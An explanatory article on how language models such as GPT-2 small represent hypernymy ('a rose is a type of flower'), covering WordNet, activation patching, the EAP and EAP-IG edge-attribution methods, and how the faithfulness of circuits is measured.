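# Hypernymy circuits in language models: how word-category relations are represented and localized

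## What are hypernymy and circuits?

Hypernymy is the relation between a word and a more general word that names its category. A rose is a type of flower, so "flower" is a hypernym of "rose", and "rose" is a hyponym of "flower". Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, can often complete a phrase like "a rose is a type of" with a suitable category. Interpretability researchers, who study how these networks work internally, have tried to find the parts that produce the answer. They call such a set of parts a circuit. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) looks for a hypernymy circuit in GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers still use because it is small enough to analyze in detail.

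### Hypernyms, hyponyms and neighbouring relations

The terms "hypernym" and "hyponym" describe where a word stands relative to another word. In the chain rose, flower, plant, "flower" is a hypernym of "rose" and a hyponym of "plant". *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) gives a test for the relation: x is a hyponym of y if native speakers accept the sentence "An x is a (kind of) y". The relation is asymmetric, since every rose is a flower but not every flower is a rose. It is also transitive, so if a rose is a flower and a flower is a plant, then a rose is a plant. A hyponym also inherits the features of its hypernym. A maple has the features that trees in general have, and it differs from other trees in the hardness of its wood, the shape of its leaves and the syrup people make from its sap.

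Hypernymy is usually transitive, with exceptions. In *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories* (Hampton, 1982), twenty students rated whether objects were chairs, beds, lamps and so on, and then whether the same objects were furniture. Many agreed that a chair is furniture and that a car seat is a chair, yet denied that a car seat is furniture. About 22% of the relevant judgments broke transitivity like this, as did about 21% in a second experiment with other categories. These rates are a poor guide to everyday language, because Hampton picked the objects so that roughly a quarter would be likely to break transitivity. More tellingly, the students in the second experiment did not change their minds about the general statements after rating the counterexamples. Hampton concluded that people hear "chairs are furniture" as a claim about typical chairs. Testing a language model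 for strict transitivity therefore holds it to a rule that people do not follow.

Psychologists have also long disputed whether people store the long-range links at all. Miller and colleagues describe a 1969 experiment in which people took longer to confirm that a canary has skin than that a canary can sing. The experimenters inferred that people store "has skin" once, with "animal", and have to move up the hierarchy to retrieve it. But people also confirm "a robin is a bird" faster than "an ostrich is a bird", although both are a single step, and findings like this led many psychologists to abandon the theory. It is similarly unclear whether a language model that completes both "a rose is a type of flower" and "a rose is a type of plant" derives the second from the first or stores two separate associations.

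Synonymy (happy, joyful) and antonymy (happy, sad) are symmetric, meaning the relation still holds when the two words are swapped. Hypernymy is not, since swapping "rose" and "flower" turns it into hyponymy. In experiments, a measure of how similar two words are therefore cannot alone identify which word is the category, because it gives the same value in both directions.

Miller and colleagues treat synonymy and antonymy as relations between word forms, and hypernymy as a relation between meanings. "Rise" and "fall" are antonyms, as are "ascend" and "descend", but most people hesitate to call "rise" and "descend" antonyms, even though their meanings are just as opposed. Hypernymy does not depend on the choice of word in this way, but it does depend on the word's sense. A flower is a plant only if "plant" means the living thing and not the factory. A language model receives only the spelling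 and has to infer the sense from context.

Word pairs for such experiments usually come from WordNet, a database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began in 1985. (Princeton no longer develops it, but other groups maintain successors.) Its basic unit is the synset, a set of words that share a meaning. The word "board" appears in one synset with "plank" and in another with "committee", so a reader who knows English can tell the two senses apart. Lexicographers linked each noun synset to its hypernym by hand, and software then added the reverse links to the hyponyms. In *WordNet*, Miller (1995) counted more than 118,000 word forms and more than 90,000 senses, and about 17% of the words had several senses. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) drew 1,000 pairs each of synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms and hyponyms from a later version,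 and added 1,000 unrelated pairs, such as "dog" and "table", for comparison.

WordNet is awkward to score models against, however. It places "bird" three steps above "canary", after "finch" and "passerine". Most people would complete "a canary is a type of" with "bird", which is correct, so anyone using WordNet for scoring has to decide how many steps to allow. WordNet also places "cat" above both "house cat" and "big cat", although most people who say "cat" mean the pet. Hanna and colleagues instead used a hand-collected list of categories and their members, and they accepted more than one correct answer, such as both "gems" and "gemstones" for diamonds.

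### The parts of a transformer

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, so anything it learns about roses and flowers comes from how people use those words, not from hypernyms programmed into it. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, traces the idea of learning meaning from usage to linguists of the 1950s, who proposed that words with similar contexts tend to have related meanings. He notes that a statistical method of the late 1980s could already detect synonymy, antonymy and hypernymy from patterns in text. Later methods gave each word one fixed vector (a list of numbers), which could not separate the two senses of "plant". Modern models compute a new vector for each word in its context, and nearly all of them use an architecture called the transformer.

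A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what happens next as a running sum, the residual stream. There is one such sum per token position. Each layer computes something from the current sum and adds the result back in, first from its attention heads and then from its MLP:

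$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{old}} + \text{(outputs of the attention heads)}$$

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

An attention head moves information between positions. It compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at that position and all earlier ones to produce a set of weights that add up to one. The head then takes a weighted mix of those vectors, transforms it, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. An MLP, or feed-forward block, processes each position separately. Its neurons respond to patterns in the vector by adding other vectors to the stream, so some researchers compare the MLP to a memory that returns a stored value when given the matching key.

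After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix that has one column for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Given "a rose is a type of", the model therefore assigns a probability to "flower", "plant", "the", and each of the tens of thousands of other tokens in its vocabulary.

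The model predicts the hypernym at the last token, "of", but "rose" appears several positions earlier. Only attention heads move information between positions, so at least one head has to carry something about the rose forward. The architecture leaves open what the head carries. An early MLP might compute "flower" at the position of "rose", and a head might then carry that result forward. Alternatively, a head might carry "rose" forward, and a later MLP might then compute "flower".

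### Patching one connection

Every component adds its output to the same running sum, so each later component receives the sum of everything added before it. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph. The nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLPs and the logits, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that receives its output.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 156 components. Hanna and colleagues report that it has 32,491 edges, a number that follows from the architecture. Each head uses its input as a query and a key, which determine the attention weights, and as a value, which is mixed according to those weights. Each use counts as a separate edge, which gives 31,320 edges into heads. Another 1,014 run into MLPs and 157 into the logits.

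Few of these edges can matter much for any one task, and activation patching is the standard way to find out which ones do. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect. For hypernymy, Hanna and colleagues use clean inputs such as "diamonds, and other", a kind of phrase that ordinarily comes just before a category name. The corrupted input replaces the item with one from another category, as in "cars, and other", where the right answer is "vehicles". The score is the probability the model gives to the correct categories minus the probability it gives to the incorrect ones.

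To test one edge, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt and saves the output of every component, then runs the clean prompt and notes the score. In a third run, again on the clean prompt, a single term changes. Suppose the edge leads from component *u* to component *v*. Normally *v* receives the sum of all earlier outputs. The researcher takes out what *u* contributed, $z_u$, and puts in what *u* produced on the corrupted prompt, $z'_u$:

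$$\text{input to } v = \text{(sum of all earlier outputs)} - z_u + z'_u$$

All other components still get the clean output of *u*. If the score falls sharply, the edge carried information that distinguishes diamonds from cars, and the model was using it. If the score hardly changes, the edge probably did not matter for this prompt.

If two edges carry the same information, corrupting either one alone does little, so testing edges one at a time underestimates the importance of both. The procedure is also slow, since it takes a separate run for every edge and larger models have many more edges. Hanna and colleagues use a faster gradient-based approximation, EAP-IG, for most of their circuits.

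Patching in activations from a corrupted prompt avoids a problem with setting a component's output to zero. Zero may be a value that the component never produces in normal use, and the model can then break for reasons unrelated to the task. The corrupted prompt also narrows what the test measures. Both "diamonds, and other" and "cars, and other" call for a plural noun that names a category, so a component that only recognises this will behave the same on both prompts, and patching it will change nothing. A circuit found with this pair is therefore a circuit for choosing *which* category to name, and the parts that recognise the need for a category may lie outside it.

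### What a circuit claims

Once the edges have scores, the researcher keeps the most important ones and checks whether they are enough. To do this, the researcher patches every edge outside the set with its corrupted value at once, so that only the chosen edges carry information about diamonds. If the model still names gems about as confidently as before, the set counts as a circuit for the task. Faithfulness measures how much of the performance remains. In principle, a circuit is the smallest set that passes the check, but in practice researchers settle for a small one, and several different sets may pass equally well.

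This is a causal claim, which is stronger than a claim of correlation. Suppose some pattern of activity in layer 5 appears whenever the text mentions a flower. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, could use the pattern to tell flowers from vehicles. But the later layers might not use it. The pattern could be a by-product of some other computation, and deleting it might not change the model's answers.

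Interventions do not necessarily close this gap either. Diera and Scherp also patch activations, but they measure the effect on a probe's output rather than on the model's next word, and they say they make no causal claim about the model's predictions. A circuit has to pass an intervention test on the model's own output, and the resulting claim covers only one model, one set of prompt pairs and one way of scoring the answer.

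### Behaviour, location and form

The question "Does the model know that a rose is a flower?" can mean several things, and evidence that answers it in one sense is often weak evidence in another.

We can test whether a language model gives the right category for a word by looking at the model's output probabilities. But right answers don't show that the model has anything like a general relation of hypernymy. Diera and Scherp cite earlier work in which language models seemed to do well on tests of word relations mainly because they had memorized particular words.

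The question can also mean where in the network the computation happens, which researchers study with patching and circuits. Ferrando and colleagues distinguish localizing a behaviour in this way from decoding what the activations represent. Decoding addresses the third thing the question can mean, which is in what form the model holds the relation. The model might have a single direction in activation space that stands for "is a type of", or it might hold thousands of unrelated facts about roses, diamonds and cars. Researchers study this with probes and with methods that break activations down into simpler features.

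A method can show how a model represents a word's category without showing which components affect its prediction, or the reverse. A probe may recover "flower" from the activations of a model that then predicts something else, and patching may identify an attention head without showing whether the vector it moves represents "rose" or already represents "flower".

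## How is a model's knowledge of hypernyms tested?

Researchers usually test whether a language model knows that a rose is a flower by giving it an unfinished sentence and checking which words get a high probability. They did this for years before anyone looked for a hypernymy circuit, mostly to find failures. Finding a circuit requires prompts that the model gets right, because if the model can't name the category, there is no category-naming behaviour to locate.

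### Early tests on BERT

Much of the early work used BERT, a model that Google researchers introduced in 2018. BERT fills in a hidden word using the words on both sides of it, so a researcher can hide the category anywhere in the sentence. GPT-2 predicts each word using only the words before it, so the category has to come last.

Mircea (2023), in *Language Model Pretraining with Lexical Semantic Relations*, cites BERT studies by Ettinger (2020), Ravichander and colleagues (2020), and Hanna and Mareček (2021) as evidence that such models do not apply hypernymy systematically. A model can name the right category for many words and still fail to use the relation elsewhere. Mircea gives the example of a news article about a cat in a taxi. A question-answering system might correctly answer yes to "Is there a cat in a taxi in this article?" and then wrongly answer no to "Is there an animal in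 a car?", even though cats are animals and taxis are cars. Such errors are hard to notice because a user would have to ask both questions to see the conflict.

Mircea also points out that earlier tests typically covered nine categories and asked only for the hypernym. With so few answers, a model could score well by favouring nine common category names. Mircea therefore built a larger set with a wide variety of nouns and tested both directions, from the member to the category and from the category to a member. The second direction is harder to score, because "rose" has only a few sensible hypernyms but "flower" has hundreds of hyponyms.

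Some of the wrong completions in Mircea's results were related to the prompt word but did not name its category. To reduce such mistakes, Mircea trained BERT-like models with an extra objective that pushed their internal representations to reflect the relations in WordNet. These models generally did better on hypernymy tasks than models trained the same way without the extra objective. Ordinary training probably falls short partly because people seldom write down what everybody knows, so sentences like "a rose is a flower" are rarer in text than one would expect for such familiar facts. These results are for BERT-like models from 2023 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about larger models trained on far more text.

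### The "and other" task

The 2024 task from Hanna and colleagues partly avoids the problem of unstated facts because its prompt, "diamonds, and other", begins a phrase that people do write. Someone who writes "diamonds, and other gems" is usually making another point about diamonds and takes for granted that they are gems. Hanna and colleagues say the prompt was inspired by patterns that the computational linguist Marti Hearst described in 1992. Hearst identified wordings, including "and other", that tend to signal hypernymy in ordinary text, so that software could search for them to collect category relations.

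The categories and members come from norms that Van Overschelde and colleagues published in 2004. Psychologists collect category norms by giving people the name of a category and asking them to list things that belong to it. The lists therefore favour members that come to mind easily. For vehicles, people write "car" far more often than "gondola". This makes the items suitable for finding a circuit, since a small model like GPT-2 small has a reasonable chance of getting them right, but a poor sample of everything a model might know about categories.

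Another advantage of norms is that the members people readily list are seldom borderline cases. This matters because the task needs a fixed list of right answers, but people treat category membership as a matter of degree. *HyperLex* (Vulić, Gerz and colleagues, 2017) contains 2,616 concept pairs and measures how strongly one concept in each pair belongs to the other's category. A fixed list can't express such degrees and would unfairly penalize a model for uncertainty about a borderline case. This is less of a problem with norms than with a random sample of nouns.

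For each clean prompt, the researchers need a corrupted prompt that names a member of another category, such as "cars, and other". In the published version of their later study, *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) add that the two prompts should have the same number of tokens, because activation patching swaps activations position by position. If "diamonds" were one token and its replacement were three, the word "other" would sit at a different position in each prompt, and the swap would mix up activations from different words. A replacement that suits one model may therefore be unsuitable for another that splits words differently.

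Hanna and colleagues then dropped the items on which performance was below 0.1, which left 198. The filter makes sense for their purpose, since averaging in prompts that the model fails would blur the result. But it makes the remaining items a poor measure of how often GPT-2 small gets a word's category right. The circuit also covers only cases where the model succeeds, and the model might handle harder or rarer words in some other way.

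### Scoring several right answers

After "diamonds, and other", both "gems" and "gemstones" are correct. The score adds up the probabilities of all the correct answers and subtracts the probabilities of all the incorrect ones:

$$m = \sum_{y \,\in\, \text{correct}} p(y) \;-\; \sum_{y \,\in\, \text{incorrect}} p(y)$$

In this example, the incorrect answers are names for the category of cars, such as "vehicles". The score ranges from −1, when all the probability goes to the wrong category, to 1, when all of it goes to the right one. It is 0 when the two get equal probability.

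Many circuit studies use a difference in logits instead. For two single words, this is the same as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

$$\text{logit}(a) - \text{logit}(b) = \log \frac{p(a)}{p(b)}$$

Comparing logits works well when there is one right answer and one wrong one, such as "she" and "he". It works badly for sets of answers, because adding logits corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so a model would score lower if it strongly preferred one correct word over another. Hanna and colleagues therefore chose probabilities for hypernymy.

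Suppose one model gives "gems" a probability of 0.30 and "gemstones" 0.0003, and another gives each of them 0.03. The first model is about five times as likely to produce a correct answer (0.3003 against 0.06). But if both models give the wrong answers the same probabilities, the second gets the better average logit difference, because the first model's low value for "gemstones" lowers its average. It shouldn't matter whether a model says "gems" or "gemstones", and with the sum of probabilities it doesn't.

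A logarithmic score can also handle several answers, since one could add up the probabilities on each side and take the logarithm of their ratio. The choice matters because the two scales weight the same change differently. If a component raises the probability of "gems" from 0.001 to 0.01, the probability difference grows by only 0.009, although the word has become ten times as likely. On a logarithmic scale, this counts as much as a rise from 0.05 to 0.5. Hanna and colleagues' score therefore gives most weight to components that matter when the right answer is already fairly probable.

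GPT-2 small scores 0.21 on average on the clean prompts. This shows that the model favours the right category over the wrong one, but it doesn't mean that the model is right 21% of the time. The score can be low even for items that have already passed a filter, because the prompt allows many other good continuations. For example, "Diamonds, and other" could continue with "precious stones", but the probability that the model gives to "precious" adds nothing to the score.

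On the corrupted prompts, with the same words counted as correct and incorrect, the average is −0.07. The negative sign is expected, since the model should prefer "vehicles" to "gems" after "cars, and other". But this preference is only a third as strong as the one on the clean prompts; equal strength would give an average of about −0.21. The preference may be weaker because the filter removed only weak clean prompts and left weak corrupted ones in.

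The two averages differ by 0.28, and a circuit has to account for that difference. A partly corrupted model that scored 0 would favor neither category, but its score would already be a quarter of the way from the corrupted average to the clean one.

### Larger models and a different wording

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, extended the task to five larger models: Llama-3 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2 7B, Mistral-v0.3 7B and OLMo 7B. The "B" stands for billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training. These were the largest models the circuit-finding methods could handle with the available memory and computing power. All five are base models, trained to continue text but not further trained to follow instructions.

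The example prompt is now "Roses are a type of", and the expected answer is "flower". The corrupted prompt replaces "roses" with "diamonds", and the score becomes the probability of "flower" minus the probability of "gem". The answer is singular, whereas the older prompt required a plural. The new wording also leaves fewer reasonable continuations, since "a type of" signals a category more directly than "and other" does.

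The models do very well, with an accuracy of 0.97 for Qwen and OLMo, 0.98 for Llama and Gemma, and 0.99 for Mistral. (The accuracy table lists Qwen 2.5, although the text says Qwen-2.) Hanna and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it is the model's single most probable next token. This is stricter than their standard for some of the grammar tasks in the same study, where the right word only has to be more probable than the wrong one. In subject-verb agreement, for example, a model passes if it gives more probability to verbs like "are" than to verbs like "is" after "The keys on the cabinet". Even with this easier standard, the five models score between 0.92 and 0.98 on agreement. They score between 0.84 and 0.87 when asked to name the country a given capital city belongs to, a task that uses the strict standard.

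GPT-2 small's 0.21 is an average difference between probabilities, while 0.97 is the share of prompts with the right top answer, so the step from one to the other shouldn't be read as a nearly fivefold improvement. If a model gives the correct answer, "gems," a probability of 0.25 and no other word more than 0.1, the prompt counts as fully correct for accuracy but scores at most 0.25 on the older measure. GPT-2 small could therefore average 0.21 and still put the right word first on most prompts.

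It is also unclear how far the two studies' items overlap. Hanna and colleagues say that the hypernymy data come from their 2024 study and that they use 500 examples per task, but the earlier set had only 198 items after filtering, with the "and other" wording. They don't explain how they got from 198 items to 500 examples. They may have returned to the unfiltered list, or paired each item with several corrupted partners. This affects how to interpret the accuracies, because items that GPT-2 small could already handle would be easy for models many times its size. It also complicates comparing the circuits, since a difference between the GPT-2 and Llama circuits could come from the model, the wording or the choice of items.

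### What the prompt pair isolates

Both prompts in a pair use the same template, so we can infer without an experiment that comparing them cancels out the effect of any component that detects only that a category should come next.

Neuroscientists use the same kind of subtraction. Hanna and colleagues describe how researchers locate language regions in the brain by comparing activity while people read sentences with activity while they read non-words. Regions that handle vision respond to both, so the comparison excludes them even though people need them to read.

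In a transformer, the subtraction can hide part of how an attention head works. Suppose a head at the last word of "diamonds, and other" attends to "diamonds" and copies information forward. Earlier components that detect the phrase "and other" may help direct it there. Those components send the head the same signal after "cars, and other", so the edges that carry this signal score near zero, while the edges that carry information about diamonds score highly. The resulting circuit can show what information the head copies without showing why it attends to that word.

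The same reasoning limits the claim that a circuit is sufficient for a task. Activations from "cars, and other" replace everything outside the circuit, and they still contain whatever the model uses to predict that a category comes next. The test therefore shows only that the circuit is sufficient to choose between gems and vehicles when the rest of the model already indicates that a category comes next. The circuit would probably do much worse if the replacement activations came from an unrelated sentence of the same length.

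The pair may also test for something broader than hypernymy, because diamonds and cars differ in much more than category. Diamonds are associated with rings, jewellers and mines, and cars with roads and petrol. A model that stored only such associations, and did not represent "is a type of", would still give "gems" more probability than "vehicles" after "diamonds". It would get a positive score, and patching would find the components that carry the association.

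The high accuracies from 2025 are some reassurance on this point. For "flower" to be the most probable word after "Roses are a type of", it has to be more probable than "garden", "petal" and every other word associated with roses, so the models do respond to the request for a category. But the score that the researchers use to find the circuit only compares "flower" with "gem", and a model could favor "flower" just because it is associated with roses, without using the rest of the prompt.

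Other prompt pairs could separate these possibilities. One option is to use more closely related categories. Roses and ferns are both garden plants, but only roses are flowers, so a general association with gardening would no longer be enough to produce the answer. Another option is to keep the word and change the relation. "Diamonds are a type of" could be paired with "Diamonds are usually made of", with the score comparing "gem" and "carbon". Information about diamonds is the same in both prompts, so it would mostly cancel out and leave the components that respond to the relation. A component that matters for both kinds of pair would be more likely to handle hypernymy specifically.

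The 2025 study uses both kinds of contrast, in different tasks. In a task about words like "ever", which English allows only in certain contexts, the researchers change "The customer" to "No customer". In the hypernymy task they change the content word instead of the grammar, so it most resembles the task about capitals, where "France, whose capital," becomes "Italy, whose capital,". In both tasks, the researchers name a thing and the model has to supply a word it has learned to connect with it. In the 2026 version, Hanna and colleagues class hypernymy as word meaning but acknowledge that some readers may prefer to class it as world knowledge.

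The similarity to factual recall also makes memorization hard to exclude. To test plurals, Hanna and colleagues invented words such as "trult", so that the models could not have seen "trults" before and had to apply a rule. Hypernymy has no simple equivalent, because an invented word has no category unless the prompt supplies one. Every item in the hypernymy set is a familiar word with a familiar category. Diera and Scherp's warning about memorized words therefore applies here too, since a model that learned each pair separately could score as well as one that learned a general relation.

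Using many items makes it somewhat less likely that the circuit reflects single memorized facts. If the researchers average each edge's score over the whole set, an edge that matters only for diamonds will get a low score, and the highest-ranked edges will be ones that matter for many words. But these shared edges might implement a general procedure for looking up facts about a noun, with the categories themselves stored one by one.

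## How is a hypernymy circuit found, and how well does it reproduce the model?

Hanna and colleagues looked for a hypernymy circuit in GPT-2 small by scoring every edge, building a connected graph from high-scoring ones and testing how faithful it was to the model. The method worked less well for hypernymy than for most of their other tasks. The circuit was large, and its quality depended heavily on how they scored the edges.

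### Estimating every edge at once

Patching all 32,491 edges one at a time on the 198 hypernymy prompts would take about 6.4 million runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates their results instead. It needs one run on the corrupted prompt ("cars, and other") and one on the clean prompt ("diamonds, and other"), followed by a backward pass. The backward pass, which is also used to train networks, computes the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes when a number inside the network changes slightly.

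The loss *L* is the task score with its sign reversed, so it goes up when the model's preference for the right category gets weaker. For an edge from component *u* to component *v*, the EAP score is

$$\text{EAP}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L(\text{clean})$$

The term in brackets is the change that patching would make to the input of *v*, and $\nabla_v L$ is the slope of the loss with respect to that input. Their product estimates how much patching would raise the loss if the slope stayed constant. An edge that helps the model choose "gems" gets a positive score, and an edge that pushes it towards "vehicles" gets a negative one. The method is fast because the two runs give the outputs of all components and the backward pass gives the slopes at all their inputs, so each edge then takes only a multiplication.

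But the slope at a single point can be badly misleading. Suppose an edge carries a single number *a*, and the loss is $L(a) = -\min(a, 1)$, which falls until *a* reaches 1 and then stays constant. On the clean prompt *a* is 2, and on the corrupted prompt it is 0. Patching the edge raises the loss from −1 to 0, a true effect of 1. But the slope at *a* = 2 is 0, so EAP gives the edge a score of (0 − 2) × 0 = 0, even though the whole task depends on it.

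An attention head that already puts nearly all its weight on "diamonds" could produce a flat stretch like this. A small change to its input would barely change the weights, but a large change could shift them entirely to other tokens.

### Averaging the slope

EAP-IG, the variant that Hanna and colleagues introduced, borrows an older technique called integrated gradients. It measures the slope at several points between the corrupted and the clean prompt and uses the average:

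$$\text{EAP-IG}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_v L\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{K}(e - e')\right)$$

Here *e* and *e′* are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts (the vectors that represent their tokens before the first layer), and *K* is the number of points. With *K* = 5, the model processes blends that are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% clean. No word corresponds to a vector that is 40% "diamonds" and 60% "cars", but the model can process it like any other vector. With *K* = 1, the model processes only the clean prompt, and the formula is the same as EAP.

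In the toy case, the five points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is −1 at the first two and 0 at the other three, so the average is −0.4 and the score is (0 − 2) × (−0.4) = 0.8. That is much closer to the true effect of 1, and more points would bring it closer still. (In a real model the blending happens at the input and *a* changes as a result, but the idea is the same.)

Hanna and colleagues chose five points after trying 2 to 50 on three tasks, none of them hypernymy. Anything above two gave similarly faithful circuits. This is surprisingly few, since integrated gradients normally needs 20 to 300 points to be accurate. One explanation they offer is that "diamonds" and "cars" are closer together than the photograph and black image that the method usually blends in computer vision.

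The other explanation is that accuracy matters less than one would expect, and the comparison with real patching supports this. EAP-IG's estimates are about as far off as EAP's. They correlate better with the real effects (above 0.8 on every task), but EAP ranks the full list of edges better. EAP-IG mostly does better on the top 50 or so edges, which determine whether a small circuit works. Even a cruder method, which averages only the slopes at the clean and corrupted prompts, did about as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject-verb agreement.

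EAP-IG also allows a different loss, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In this version, called EAP-IG-KL, an edge is important if patching it changes the model's predictions in any way. For example, a change in the probability of "precious" after "diamonds, and other" counts, although the task score doesn't include it. Plain EAP can't use this loss because, on the clean prompt, the divergence between the model and itself is at its minimum of zero. The slope there is also zero, so every edge would score zero.

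### From scores to a circuit

Hanna and colleagues build the circuit with a greedy search that starts at the logits and works backwards. At each step, the search considers every edge that leads into a component already in the circuit. It adds the edge with the largest score, ignoring the sign, along with the component where that edge begins. This avoids adding edges that have no path to the logits. Simply keeping the *n* edges with the largest scores would include many of these, such as an edge into an attention head whose output no other edge carries onward.

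At first, the only candidates are the 157 edges into the logits. The search adds the candidate with the largest score to the circuit. If that edge comes from an attention head in layer 9, for example, the edges into that head also become candidates. This repeats until the circuit has *n* edges. Because the search picks each edge by its score alone, it can miss a better circuit that begins with a low-scoring edge. Finding the best circuit exactly is probably infeasible.

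Some components in the finished circuit may have no incoming edges. They would receive only corrupted inputs and output exactly what they do on "cars, and other", so the researchers remove them. Removing one component can leave a later one without inputs, so they repeat this until nothing changes. For subject-verb agreement, the pruning deleted EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges entirely, because they lacked the essential edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP.

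When the researchers then test what remains for faithfulness, with every other edge corrupted, each component *v* receives

$$\sum_{u} \left[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\right]$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from *u* to *v* belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. The output $z_u$ comes from this particular run, so it may differ from the normal clean output if *u* itself received some corrupted inputs. If the circuit contains every edge, the result is the normal model on "diamonds, and other". If it contains none, the result is the model on "cars, and other".

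The task scores have different ranges, so the researchers convert them to a common scale:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

Here *m* is the circuit's score, and *b* and *b′* are the full model's average scores on clean and corrupted inputs. For hypernymy in GPT-2 small, *b* is 0.21 and *b′* is −0.07, so a circuit that is 85% faithful scores −0.07 + 0.85 × 0.28 = 0.168.

### The 2024 results

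Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that are at least 85% faithful and contain 1–2% of the model's edges, or roughly 325 to 650 edges in GPT-2 small. For most tasks they stopped the search at 1,000 edges, but for hypernymy they had to continue to 2,000, about 6% of the model's edges.

At that size, the EAP-IG-KL circuit was fully faithful. The EAP circuit reached only about half of full faithfulness, which corresponds to a score of about 0.07, a third of the full model's preference for the right category. Circuits built from real patching scores also fell short of full faithfulness, even though the other methods are supposed to approximate real patching.

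The fully faithful circuit shows that 94% of the edges can carry information about cars without weakening the model's preference for "gems". But the circuit isn't very useful as an explanation yet, because a person would struggle to work out what it computes. Even if all 156 components took part, each would have about 13 incoming edges on average.

The researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and on the open model Pythia-2.8B. They left out real patching because it takes a lot of compute, and they measured faithfulness on only 100 examples per task. EAP-IG again did better than EAP wherever the two differed, and the hypernymy circuit was again especially hard to find.

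### Components that work against the answer

EAP-IG-KL produced a better circuit than the measurements it approximates, which is suspicious. Hanna and colleagues warn that it may have scored well by missing components that push the model away from the right answer. Those components contribute to the model's behavior, so a circuit without them is incomplete even if it performs well.

Suppose four edges account for the whole 0.28 difference between the clean and corrupted scores, with additive effects of +0.18, +0.12, −0.10 and +0.08. A method that ranks them correctly by size and keeps three will include the harmful edge. Its circuit recovers 0.20 of the 0.28, so it is 71% faithful. A method that misses the harmful edge will keep the three helpful ones, recover 0.38 and get a faithfulness of 136%. A circuit can also reach 100% by leaving out a harmful edge and a helpful one of the same size.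 The researchers rank edges by absolute score because ranking by positive score would raise performance but drop the harmful edges.

Still, it would be odd for the KL loss in particular to cause this problem, because patching a harmful component also changes the model's predictions. That increases the divergence, so the component should get a high score. The warning is a good reason to check the circuit, but the 2024 results don't show that any harmful components are missing.

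Real patching could also have done worse because it tests each edge separately. In the toy case, suppose *a* is the sum of two edges that each carry 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching either edge alone lowers *a* from 2 to 1, which leaves the loss unchanged, so real patching gives both edges a score of 0. EAP-IG gives each of them 0.4. A circuit built from the exact scores of real patching would leave out both edges and fail, while one built from EAP-IG's rougher estimates would keep them. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that scoring edges independently may work less well than ACDC, an earlier method that removes edges one at a time and tests the remaining circuit each time.

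Completeness is hard to test directly. One approach is to disable random components in both the circuit and the full model and check whether the two still behave alike. This takes a lot of computation, and it is unclear which components to disable.

Some components also have almost no effect until another is removed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) study this in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, using indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, three attention heads help write the correct name to the output. Removing all three changes the model's original margin of 2.57 between the names by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over.

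EAP-IG identifies these backups only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.581 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gong and colleagues instead measured how much each head's effect grows after the three main heads are removed, which raised the score to 0.941. When they added the heads they found to the circuit, their measure of its incompleteness fell from 0.47 to 0.24. The method requires identifying the main heads first. This is easy for IOI because earlier researchers had already labelled them individually, but a hypernymy circuit of 2,000 edges has no equally obvious starting point.

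*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) measures faithfulness differently, using KL divergence to compare the circuit's whole next-token distribution with the full model's. A circuit that left out harmful parts and so predicted "gems" more confidently than the full model would score worse under this measure, although it scores better under the probability difference. KL divergence would still miss dormant backups, since they have little effect on the intact model's output.

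### How the test changes the score

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how researchers test it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested circuits from earlier studies while varying the details of the test. The original indirect object identification (IOI) study replaced whole components with their average output over other prompts, and reported that its circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance. When Miller and colleagues replaced individual edges instead, which fits the original hypothesis better, the median rose well above 100%. Scores fell when they took replacement values from a single corrupted prompt instead of an average, and when they replaced activations at every token position.

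The hypernymy test uses individual edges, a single corrupted prompt and all token positions. Hanna and colleagues expected averages to give results similar to those from the single prompt. The IOI experiments give some reason to doubt this, although the difference was statistically significant for whole components but not for edges.

Faithfulness also depends on whether researchers average the scores before or after converting them to percentages. Suppose that the full model scores 0.50 on "diamonds" and −0.10 on its corrupted partner, and that the circuit scores 0.20. The circuit is then 50% faithful. If the corresponding scores for "trout" are 0.12, 0.02 and 0.22, the circuit is 200% faithful. The average of the two percentages is 125%, but averaging the scores first gives (0.21 + 0.04) / (0.31 + 0.04), or 71%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gave substantially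 higher figures for IOI.

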